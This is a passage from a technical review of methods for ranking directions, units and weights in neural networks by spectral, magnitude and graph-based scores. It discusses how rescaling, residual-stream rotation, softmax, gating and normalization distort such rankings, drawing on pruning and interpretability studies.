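The decay rates clearly have a large causal effect. It is less clear that the eigenvalues explain why scaling $\alpha$ works better than scaling the time step $\Delta$. That advantage appears in all three models at 64,000 tokens but only in Mamba-2 at 16,000. In a simpler experiment, Lu and colleagues multiplied either $\alpha$ or $\Delta$ by 2 or 3 in every layer, and scaling $\alpha$ gave much lower perplexity. But the eigenvalues depend only on the product $\alpha\Delta$, so both changes affect them the same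 way. The difference must come from $\bar B_t$, which also contains the time step and determines how strongly each token enters the state. The fitted factors roughly halved perplexity even on passages of 2,000 tokens, where the original models still worked well, so they did more than repair a failure on long texts.

### Removing states

Pruning tests a related question: which coordinates of the state can a model do without? Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, rank the coordinates by the total squared output that a single input pulse produces through them. If coordinate $i$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, input weights $B_i$ and output weights $C_i$, the squared output after $t$ steps is $|\lambda_i|^{2t}\,\|B_i\|^2\|C_i\|^2$. Adding this up over all steps gives

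$$E_i = \frac{\|B_i\|^2\,\|C_i\|^2}{1 - |\lambda_i|^2}.$$

The denominator multiplies the score of a slow coordinate with an eigenvalue of 0.99 by about 50, and that of a fast one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 by only 1.3. But the fast coordinate still scores higher if its weights make $\|B_i\|^2\|C_i\|^2$ a hundred times larger than the slow one's. The formula treats each coordinate separately, so it leaves out the kind of cancellation that appears in Koulakov and colleagues' formula. Balanced truncation, an older method from control theory, accounts for such interactions by changing the coordinates.

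Padhy and colleagues tested the score on S5, a state-space model whose transition matrix does not depend on the input. On long-sequence tasks, they removed an average of 60.8% of the coordinates without retraining, and accuracy fell by only 0.29% on average. The score can therefore identify coordinates that contribute little to the model's accuracy. However, all the scoring formulas they compared also include the input and output weights, so the results don't show how much worse a ranking by eigenvalue alone would be.

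In Mamba, the input and output weights change with every token, so a fixed score of this kind does not apply directly. *PerfMamba* (2025) ranks Mamba's states by the average size of their time steps. *SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025) multiplies the square of each decay parameter, which Mamba stores as $\log \alpha_i$, by the summed squared activation of its coordinate, and ranks the parameters by the result. Tuo and Wang set the lowest-ranked half to zero in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model. Accuracy did not fall on most of the question-answering and reasoning tasks, but the model became worse at predicting text.

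Setting $\log \alpha_i$ to zero, however, changes the decay rate $\alpha_i$ to one without deleting the coordinate, which continues to store information. The score also tends to select parameters that are already close to zero, so many of the decay rates may have changed only a little. The experiment suggests that half of the decay rates need not be exact, but the model may still depend on their coordinates.

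## From directions back to neurons and single connections

A leading direction does not single out particular neurons or connections. It usually has a nonzero entry for nearly every unit in the layer, and one term of an SVD, $\sigma u v^\top$, contributes to nearly every weight. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is almost 17 million weights. Pruning units, or tracing a decision to a few of them, therefore requires converting the directions into a ranking of units or weights. There are several ways to do this, and some measure little more than the size of the weights.

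### Adding up loadings

A unit's loading on a direction is its entry in that vector. The simplest score for unit $j$ adds up its squared loadings, weighting each direction by its singular value:

$$\text{Imp}(j) = \sum_i \sigma_i^{\alpha}\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the loading of unit $j$ on direction $i$, and $\alpha$ is typically 1 or 2.

For the SVD of a weight matrix, $\alpha = 2$ gives a familiar result. If the sum includes every direction, then

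$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, v_{ij}^2 = (W^\top W)_{jj} = \sum_k W_{kj}^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared weights attached to unit $j$. One could get the same ranking without any decomposition. Keeping only the leading directions gives the squared weights of the truncated matrix instead.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies the score to a different matrix, which is meant to take the output into account. For one chosen input, let $B$ contain the derivatives of all hidden activations with respect to the input, and let $C$ contain the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer, with zeros for earlier layers. The directions $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $M = BB^\top C^\top C$, and the $\sigma_i$ are the square roots of its eigenvalues. (Control theorists call $BB^\top$ and $C^\top C$ Gramians.)

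Moon demonstrates this on two tiny networks with given weights and does not test it by ablation. The first network has one input, one output and two hidden layers of two units each, and its numbers are enough to work out what an intervention would do. The last column below shows how much the output's slope of 0.288 would fall if we held that unit fixed while changing the input slightly.

| Unit | Response to the input | Direct effect on the output | Moon's score | Fall in slope |
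|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 | 0.32 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 | −0.03 |

The score ranks the first unit of layer 1 well ahead, but holding the first unit of layer 2 fixed has the larger effect. With one input and one output, $M$ equals the number $CB$ times the matrix $BC$, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $B$, so the readout weights in $C$ can change the scale of the scores but not their order. As in the two-unit recurrent network, the left eigenvector, here $C$, contains information about effects on the output that the right eigenvector lacks.

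The scores also depend on the input. In Moon's second network, the leading singular value fell from 0.198 to about 0.060 at an input where the units were nearly saturated, and the leading direction shifted towards the units that were still responsive.

### Principal weights

One can also rank single weights, rather than units, by their size in a low-rank approximation. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this ranking to decide which weights to fine-tune. The method computes a truncated SVD $W_r$ of each matrix $W$, finds the roughly 5% of positions where the entries of $W_r$ are largest in absolute value, and trains only the entries of $W$ at those positions, which the paper calls principal weights. It repeats the selection at intervals during training.

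This selection differs greatly from choosing the largest weights directly. The two selections overlap by around 20% in query and key matrices, but by only about 5% in the MLP up-projections and down-projections. If each method picks 5% of a matrix, chance alone would produce a 5% overlap.

To test whether the principal weights matter, the researchers added random noise (scale 0.01) to them in LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity rose sharply, and the model's probability of answering "Spain" to a prompt about Madrid's location eventually fell to zero. Accuracy also dropped to zero in a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The same noise had little effect on weights selected by other criteria.

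These are large causal effects, but the arrangement of the selected positions could explain part of them. The largest entries of a low-rank matrix tend to share a few rows and columns, and noise concentrated in this way has a larger maximum gain (largest singular value) than scattered noise. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, noise of standard deviation $s$ on 5% of the entries has a largest singular value of about $29s$ if the entries are chosen at random and about $61s$ if they form one square block. Liu and colleagues observed this effect even in random matrices, which have no learned structure. Noise at the positions their method selected raised the largest singular value much more than noise at random positions or on the largest weights. A better control would shuffle the rows and columns of the selected pattern, which keeps the noise equally concentrated but moves it to other units.

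The fine-tuning results are a more direct comparison of the selection rules. The table gives the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on seven arithmetic tests. All the sparse methods train the same number of weights.

| Weights trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 72.8% |
| Low-rank update (LoRA) | 72.9% |
| Those with the largest gradients | 71.8% |
| The largest weights | 72.6% |
| Principal weights | 73.7% |

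Principal weights score about one percentage point higher. In a separate comparison, selecting weights from an approximation built from the largest singular values also worked better than using the smallest or a random set, which supports using the leading directions. However, the published scores are the best of five settings for how many weights to train, chosen using the test results. In this model, principal weights beat full fine-tuning at only two of the five settings.

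Liu and colleagues conclude that these weights are critical for both existing knowledge and new tasks. Fine-tuning accuracy is evidence only about new tasks, because training a weight can help the model learn a task even if that weight has little influence on its current decisions. The advantage of training these weights may also depend on the kind of training. In Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, training only the weights that contribute most to the leading directions performed worse than any other restriction they tried.

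### Eigenvalues that belong to single units

Another approach builds the network so that each eigenvalue belongs to one unit from the start. An ordinary feedforward layer has no useful eigenvalues of this kind. If one puts the $N$ sending units and the $M$ receiving units into a single square matrix, the weights occupy one block below the diagonal and everything else is zero:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

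All the eigenvalues of this matrix are zero, whatever the weights are. Buffoni, Civitelli and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Pruning of Fully Connected Layers*, therefore write $A = \Phi\Lambda\Phi^{-1}$ and train the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$ and the eigenvectors in $\Phi$ directly. $\Phi$ is the identity matrix plus a block $\phi$ in the position of $W$, which makes the inverse simply $2I - \Phi$. Multiplying out gives the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$:

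$$w_{ij} = (\lambda_j - \lambda_i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

They then set the eigenvalues of the sending units to zero, so that $w_{ij} = -\lambda_i\phi_{ij}$. Each remaining eigenvalue scales all the incoming weights of one receiving unit, and they remove the units with the smallest $|\lambda_i|$ first.

They tested two versions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The first trains eigenvalues and eigenvectors together, then prunes. The second keeps random eigenvectors fixed while it trains the eigenvalues, prunes, and then trains the eigenvectors of the remaining units. They compared both with a conventionally trained network, pruned by the sum of each unit's absolute incoming weights.

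With one hidden layer of 500 units, pruning by eigenvalue after training could remove about 70% of the units before accuracy fell, compared with about 60% for pruning by incoming weights. With three hidden layers, the figures were about 60% and 20%, and the two-stage version kept its accuracy with up to about 90% of the units removed. But in one test on handwritten digits with ReLU units, pruning by incoming weights worked slightly better than pruning by eigenvalue after training. The two-stage version also had the advantage of training after pruning, which the conventional network did not get.

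The eigenvalues are also closely related to weight magnitudes. The length of unit $i$'s incoming weight vector is $|\lambda_i|$ times the length of row $i$ of $\phi$. When the rows of $\phi$ are random and fixed, they all have nearly the same length, so ranking units by eigenvalue is almost the same as ranking them by incoming weights. When training changes both factors, the eigenvalue alone no longer indicates the size of the weights, because doubling $\lambda_i$ and halving row $i$ of $\phi$ leaves every weight the same. Any useful ranking by eigenvalue then depends on how training happens to divide the weight between $\lambda_i$ and row $i$ of $\phi$.

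In *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024) reduce this ambiguity by multiplying each eigenvalue by the norm of its eigenvector. They put the eigenvalues on the sending side, so that each one belongs to an input feature, and add a penalty that pushes unneeded eigenvalues to zero. If the norm covers only the trained entries, the product equals the length of the feature's outgoing weight vector.

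The method worked well on artificial data with known answers. In one dataset, only some of 20 features differed between two classes. The method gave the irrelevant features scores of zero and gave the others scores that rose with the distance between the class averages. In a second dataset, features were informative only in pairs, so testing each feature on its own would have missed all of them. The method gave both members of a pair the same score, in proportion to how informative the pair was.

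*How a student becomes a teacher* (2023) uses a similar method to estimate how many units a task needs. Student networks with hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units learned to imitate a fixed teacher with 20 hidden units. When the student was larger than the teacher, removing the units that training had pushed to zero left about as many units as the teacher had.

### Units as nodes in a graph

Eigenvector centrality comes from the study of social networks. A person's score is proportional to the sum of their neighbours' scores, so the scores form the leading eigenvector of the matrix of connections. This fails for a feedforward network because, as noted above, all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero. Researchers have to either define a different graph or change the score.

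In *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025) link two units in the same layer if the cosine similarity of their incoming weights is above a threshold, and use that similarity as the link's strength. They remove the units with the lowest entries in the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix of link strengths, then fine-tune the remaining network.

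On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the image classifier VGG16 reached 30.9% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing 30% of the units by a standard magnitude-based method gave 28.7%, while removing 30% by centrality gave 43.1% and removing 90% by centrality gave 45.5%. The gain probably came from a smaller network being easier to fine-tune on this small dataset, since it is unlikely that nine tenths of the units were harmful. The choice of units may have mattered too, because magnitude pruning did not bring the same benefit, but the comparison lacks random pruning at the same sizes.

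The score is higher for units that resemble others, which is a strange definition of importance. Suppose three units have identical incoming weights and a fourth is unlike any of them. The leading eigenvector is $(1,1,1,0)/\sqrt3$, so the fourth unit scores zero and is removed first, although it may be the only one that detects its pattern. One could merge the other three into a single unit without changing the network's output.

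Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner (2024), in *LLM-Rank*, use the real connections and a version of PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. Leaving out a term that is equal for all units in a fully connected layer, the score of unit $i$ in layer $k$ is

$$\phi_i^{(k)} = a \sum_j \frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_l |W_{lj}|}\,\phi_j^{(k-1)} + b\,\frac{\|X_i\|}{\sum_l \|X_l\|},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\|X_i\|$ measures the size of the unit's activations on sample data. Each unit divides its score among the units of the next layer in proportion to the absolute weights, and every unit also receives something for its own activity. Scores flow only forwards, so a unit's outgoing weights have no effect on its own score.

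When the researchers removed 10% to 50% of the units from four small image classifiers, this ranking preserved more of the original accuracy than the alternatives. Its average lead was 9.3 percentage points over random removal, 2.4 over ranking by weights, and 1.3 over ranking by activations alone. The formula already includes activations, so the graph adds little beyond them.

For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues join the MLP layers into one long chain and prune only those layers. They compare this method with removing the units that have the smallest weights and with SliceGPT, which rotates the residual stream onto its principal components and removes the smallest ones. The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on six multiple-choice tests.

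| Share of parameters removed | LLM-Rank | SliceGPT | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 5% | 49.5% | 43.5% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 43.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% |
| 20% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.7% |
| 30% | 31.2% | 32.3% | 31.9% |

Four of these tests have four options and two have two, so guessing would average about 33%. The graph score is clearly better for small cuts. At cuts of 20% or more, every version of the model scores about what guessing would give, so the order of the methods is not meaningful. The comparison did not include activations alone, which had come closest on the small networks.

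### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Several of these scores reduce to weight magnitude, so it helps to know how well magnitude indicates a connection's importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three image classifiers, using "neuron" to mean a single weight.

The researchers first set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the top tenth by effect and the top tenth by magnitude shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. Chance would give 10%, so magnitude is somewhat informative about importance, but most of the largest weights are not among the most important by this test. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of a single weight in a large network is barely distinguishable from noise. That noise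 would also lower the overlap.

The second test changed whole groups of weights. Adding the same constant to every weight in the largest tenth lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. The loss was 15 points for the next tenth, 1 point for the smallest tenth, and 6 points for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights instead widened the gap, with a loss of 74 points for the largest tenth and 5 for a random tenth, but this test is biased because multiplication changes large weights more.

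Finally, they set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept those weights at zero and retrained the rest. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. Without that tenth, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance. They then divided that tenth further and found that the permanent damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered almost completely from losing other parts.

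The group tests and the test of single weights may give different results because some weights can compensate for the loss of others. But the narrow band is surprising and may have a technical cause. Both ResNets have a scale factor for every channel, usually close to 1 and therefore much larger than an ordinary weight. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these (about 0.04% of its parameters) and ResNet-50 has 26,560 (about 0.1%). If the ranking included them, the band would consist largely of scale factors, and setting those to zero would shut off whole channels. This is a guess, since the paper's formulas include only convolutional weights, but it would be easy to check.

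### Rescaling a unit

There is a more basic objection to all rankings by weight size: the same function can have many different sets of weights. Take two ReLU units with the input weights $\text{diag}(2, 1)$ and the output weights $(1, 1)$:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The leading singular vector of the input matrix lies on unit 1. Now multiply the input weight of unit 2 by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. Because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, the output is the same for every input:

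$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(10x_2).$$

The input matrix is now $\text{diag}(2, 10)$, and its leading singular vector lies on unit 2.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2, before | Unit 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Loading score with $\alpha = 2$ | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Incoming times outgoing weight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of output when ablated, for the input (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

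The largest entry of a rank-one approximation also moves from the first connection to the second, and the input feature with the largest outgoing weights changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Activation variance is no more reliable as a measure, since the variance of unit 2 rises a hundredfold. The unit's squared sensitivity falls by the same factor, so the product of variance and squared sensitivity stays the same, which is a good reason to use the product.

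This freedom also exists outside ReLU networks. The MLPs of Llama models multiply two projections of the input unit by unit, and one of the two has no nonlinear function. Scaling any row of that projection and compensating in the next matrix would change the choice of principal weights without changing any predictions. Networks with batch normalization, such as ResNets, don't need the compensation. The normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation, so multiplying all the channel's incoming weights by 10 has practically no effect.

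Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours some of these scales over others. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight vector of length $p$ and an outgoing one of length $q$. Scaling the first by $c$ and the second by $1/c$ gives a penalty of $c^2p^2 + q^2/c^2$, which is smallest when both have length $\sqrt{pq}$. In a network that has settled into this balance, ranking units by the length of their incoming weights is the same as ranking them by $pq$, which rescaling does not change. This may be part of why magnitude pruning often works, but it gives no guarantee for a network trained differently.

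### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers have a second freedom, the rotation of the residual stream that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out. If $R$ is a rotation, each matrix that reads from the stream becomes $WR^\top$ and each matrix that writes to it becomes $RW$, and the two cancel because $R^\top R = I$. (One first has to absorb the normalization's scale factors into the neighbouring matrices.)

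Rotating the stream doesn't change the singular values, and the singular vectors on the stream's side rotate with it. A direction therefore keeps its word list, variance and causal effect, but its loading on each coordinate changes. Suppose one MLP unit writes the vector $(3, 0)$ to two coordinates of the stream and another writes $(1.8, 1.8)$. The first unit has the largest connection, with a weight of 3. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the vectors are $(2.12, 2.12)$ and $(0, 2.55)$, and the second unit has the largest connection. The vectors' lengths are still 3 and 2.55, so the rotation changes the ranking of connections but not the ranking of whole units by length.

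The nonlinear function rules out such a rotation inside an MLP. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses this constraint to explain an earlier finding that the individual units of image classifiers are more meaningful than random rotations of them. The paper still treats the leading singular vectors of each layer as the features most important to the network.

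The table compares how the rankings respond to each change in an MLP layer of a transformer with ReLU units.

| Ranking | Rescaling the ranked units | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| MLP units by loading score or incoming weights | Changes | Stays the same |
| MLP units by cosine centrality | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| MLP units by PageRank | Changes | Changes |
| Single connections by size, before or after low-rank approximation | Changes | Changes |
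| MLP units by length of incoming times length of outgoing weights | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| MLP units by effect of ablation | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A measure of what a unit contributes to the function must be unaffected by both changes, but that is not enough. Cosine centrality meets this requirement and still favours duplicates. The product of weight lengths also meets it, yet can be high for a unit that is never active.

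The symmetries are a weaker objection to methods that choose which weights to train further. Adam adjusts each weight separately, so a rotated copy of a model would make the same predictions at first but learn differently afterwards. Principal weights could therefore be a good choice for fine-tuning one particular set of matrices, even though an equivalent model would have different principal weights.

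## Where nonlinear layers break the ranking

Even a ranking unaffected by rescaling and rotation can put directions in the wrong order, because a nonlinear step nearly always lies between a direction and the network's decision. The main nonlinear steps in transformers are softmax, the activation functions and gates inside MLPs, and normalization. Each can cancel a very large change or let a small one change the decision.

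### Softmax

Softmax turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

Adding 100 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{100}$, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a unit step along some direction of the final vector adds 100 to every logit in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The step moves the logits a distance of $100\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 22{,}361$, which would put the direction at or near the top of the spectrum of $W_U$ even though it doesn't change any prediction.

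For the unembedding matrix, subtracting the average row from every row before computing the SVD fixes the problem. Attention heads have the same problem but no equally simple fix. If all the tokens in a text share a component, it adds the same amount to each of their attention scores, and softmax removes that amount. A singular direction of $W_{QK}$ that responds to the shared component can therefore account for most of every score without affecting where the head attends.

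Softmax also saturates. If one of two logits leads by 10, its probability is 0.99995, and reducing the lead by 2 lowers this only to 0.9997. If the lead is 2, the same reduction lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. So a direction with a fixed effect on the logits can have a large or negligible effect on the probabilities, depending on the input.

### ReLU and gates

Suppose a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(Wx)$ with $W = \text{diag}(10, 1)$. For the input $(-3, 2)$, the product $Wx$ is $(-30, 2)$ and the output is $(0, 2)$. The first direction has ten times the gain of the second, but small changes along it don't affect the output at this input because the first unit is off.

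One can write this as

$$\text{ReLU}(Wx) = D(x)\,W x,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. At $(-3, 2)$, the matrix in use is $D(x)W = \text{diag}(0, 1)$, and its leading direction is the second axis. At $(3, 2)$ both units are on, and the leading direction is the first axis. A layer with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ such patterns, each with its own SVD. The SVD of the stored matrix describes only the pattern in which every unit is on, which may never occur. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *Weight-based interpretability*, give this as the main obstacle to understanding networks from their weights: the only way to find out what a ReLU will do is to give it an input.

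Most current language models use gated MLPs like those of Llama, whose hidden units compute

$$\phi(w_i^\top x)\,(v_i^\top x), \qquad \phi(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z).$$

The first factor acts as a gate on the second. If $v_i^\top x = 100$, the unit's activation is about −0.05 when $w_i^\top x = -10$ and about 286 when $w_i^\top x = 3$. The singular values of the matrix with rows $v_i$ are the same in both cases. A direction that looks minor in one matrix can therefore be decisive because it opens the gate for a direction in the other matrix.

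### Normalization

Many recent models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates:

$$\text{norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}.$$

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them, while RMSNorm only rescales them. In both, every coordinate affects the scale of all the others. For example, let $h = (10, 1)$ under RMSNorm, and suppose the readout uses only the second coordinate. The root mean square is 7.11, so the output is $1/7.11 = 0.14$. If we set the first coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.71 and the output rises tenfold, even though the readout ignores that coordinate.

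| How one estimates the output without the first coordinate | Output |
|---|---|
| Readout weights, with the divisor held at 7.11 | 0.14 |
| Derivative at (10, 1), extended to the full deletion | 0.28 |
| Actual deletion | 1.41 |

Normalization also completely cancels any change that multiplies $h$ by a positive number, such as lengthening it along its own direction. Massive activations can make up most of a vector's length, so a small push along them has little effect, but deleting them rescales everything else.

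Ignoring normalization causes large errors in practice. A popular shortcut, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by $W_U$ while holding the final divisor fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this shortcut with the true direct effect, found by subtracting the component's output from the final vector and normalizing again. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect.

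They then built versions of GPT-2 without normalization by replacing each divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. Their prediction loss was only slightly higher, and the shortcut's error fell to zero, as it must once the divisor no longer depends on the input.

Normalization can also hide the damage from an ablation. Removing a component often shortens the final vector, and the normalization then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024) show this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. The last MLP in that model runs in parallel with the last attention layer, so only the final normalization could change when the head was removed. Even a 2% increase in scale can matter because it applies to the whole logit. If the other components give the correct token a logit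 of 15, the increase adds 0.3, which would offset more than half the loss of a head that contributed 0.5.

### Neurons that change confidence

Cancedda's results suggested that the singular values of $W_U$ should be a good guide to importance after the last attention heads, but some neurons in the last MLP layer are an exception. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these entropy neurons, which have large outgoing weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

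In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of $W_U$ drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the few directions after that point. They affect the output through the final normalization. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ that is at right angles to $h$ and that $W_U$ maps to zero. With RMS normalization, every logit is then multiplied by

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}}.$$

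The order of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between their logits shrink. If $h$ and the added vector both have length 10, the factor is 0.71. With only two tokens, a logit gap of 4 becomes 2.83, and the leading token's probability falls from 98% to 94%.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the normalization's divisor change and once holding it fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the effect with a fixed divisor was only a small fraction of the total effect. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including in LLaMA 2 7B.

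Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small has a large effect on the model's predictions for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. This reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes the model less confident, which raises its loss slightly when it is right and lowers it a lot when it is confidently wrong.

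Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. Part of this difference came from the extra training, because ablation already had a weaker effect in a copy that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with its normalization in place. The model without normalization had also become overconfident, and they suspect that the loss of these neurons' effect is only part of the cause.

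Entropy neurons may influence answers as well as confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them switched models between answering from the context and answering from stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling alone cannot explain this, because it preserves the order of the logits unless a fixed offset is left unscaled. The neurons' small direct effects might be enough to decide between two nearly tied answers.

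### A layer with an exact decomposition

A bilinear MLP is a nonlinear layer with an exact eigendecomposition. It is a gated MLP without the function $\phi$, so each hidden unit computes $(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) report in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that these layers do almost as well as the usual gated ones in language models.

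To analyse the layer, one first chooses an output direction $u$, such as the readout vector for the digit 5. If $P$ is the matrix that maps the hidden units to the output, unit $a$ contributes to $u$ with weight $c_a$, the $a$-th entry of $P^\top u$. The output along $u$ is then

$$y_u = \sum_a c_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top \Big(\sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top\Big)\, x.$$

The matrix in brackets is generally not symmetric, but one can split it into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part $A$, with $A^\top = -A$. The second part contributes nothing, because $x^\top A x = x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x$, which is possible only if it is zero. This leaves the interaction matrix

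$$B_u = \frac12 \sum_a c_a\left(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\right).$$

Because $B_u$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length one, so that

$$B_u = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^\top, \qquad y_u = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

This is the layer's exact output for every input. The matrix already includes the readout, and rescaling a hidden unit's weights does not change the matrix as long as the product of the unit's input and output scales stays the same. For a decision between two classes, $u$ can be the difference between their readout vectors, which also removes anything that softmax would cancel.

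Pearce and colleagues trained a small image classifier with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two respond to the lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to patterns that count against a 5. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between separate training runs.

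Another test used a puzzle with a known answer. A network had learned to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the others had magnitudes of at most 0.04. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue matched the picture. Its contribution to the output depends on the square of its dot product with the image, which is large for both the picture and its negative, so this single eigenvector was enough for the task.

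For a causal test, they used the eigenvectors to make patterns that would fool the digit classifier when added to an image. They adjusted each pattern to activate only one of the ten leading eigenvectors. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, and pushed the answers towards the intended digit. They made the patterns without using training data or running the network.

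One of these attacks shows why the ranking still depends on the input. In a classifier trained without added noise, some leading eigenvectors had large entries at the edge of the image, where fewer than 1% of the images have any ink. A pattern confined to those pixels caused the classifier to make mistakes. On ordinary digits, the same entries have almost no effect on the output because the pixels they multiply are nearly always zero.

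More generally, a term's average contribution is $\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[(q_i^\top x)^2]$, so a term with a large eigenvalue can contribute little on typical inputs, just as one with a large singular value can. We can tell from a bilinear layer's weights what it computes, but not which inputs it will receive.

Eigenvectors can also be misleading one at a time. Suppose the output is the product $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is 0. The decomposition is

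$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, the two terms are $+\frac14$ and $-\frac14$, which cancel. Keeping only the positive eigenvector would give an output of $\frac14$ instead of 0.

In a language model with six bilinear layers, trained on children's stories, one feature in the fourth layer becomes active when an emotional word and a negation such as "not" appear together. The feature's interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An emotional word alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. Together, the two contributions had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's true value when the feature was active.

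Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested the approximation more widely in three language models. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. They counted only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower otherwise. They did not test how using so few eigenvectors would affect the accuracy of next-word predictions.

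### A linear map for one input

Near a single input, an ordinary network can still be approximated by a linear map, usually the Jacobian. Small input changes along the Jacobian's leading singular directions change the output most. The approximation can be good for a single transformer layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found an error of about 5% for small perturbations.

Derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, but an ablation or a swap is a much larger change. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues expected this estimate to be more accurate in GPT-2 without normalization, but its accuracy stayed about the same, so other nonlinear steps must cause much of the error.

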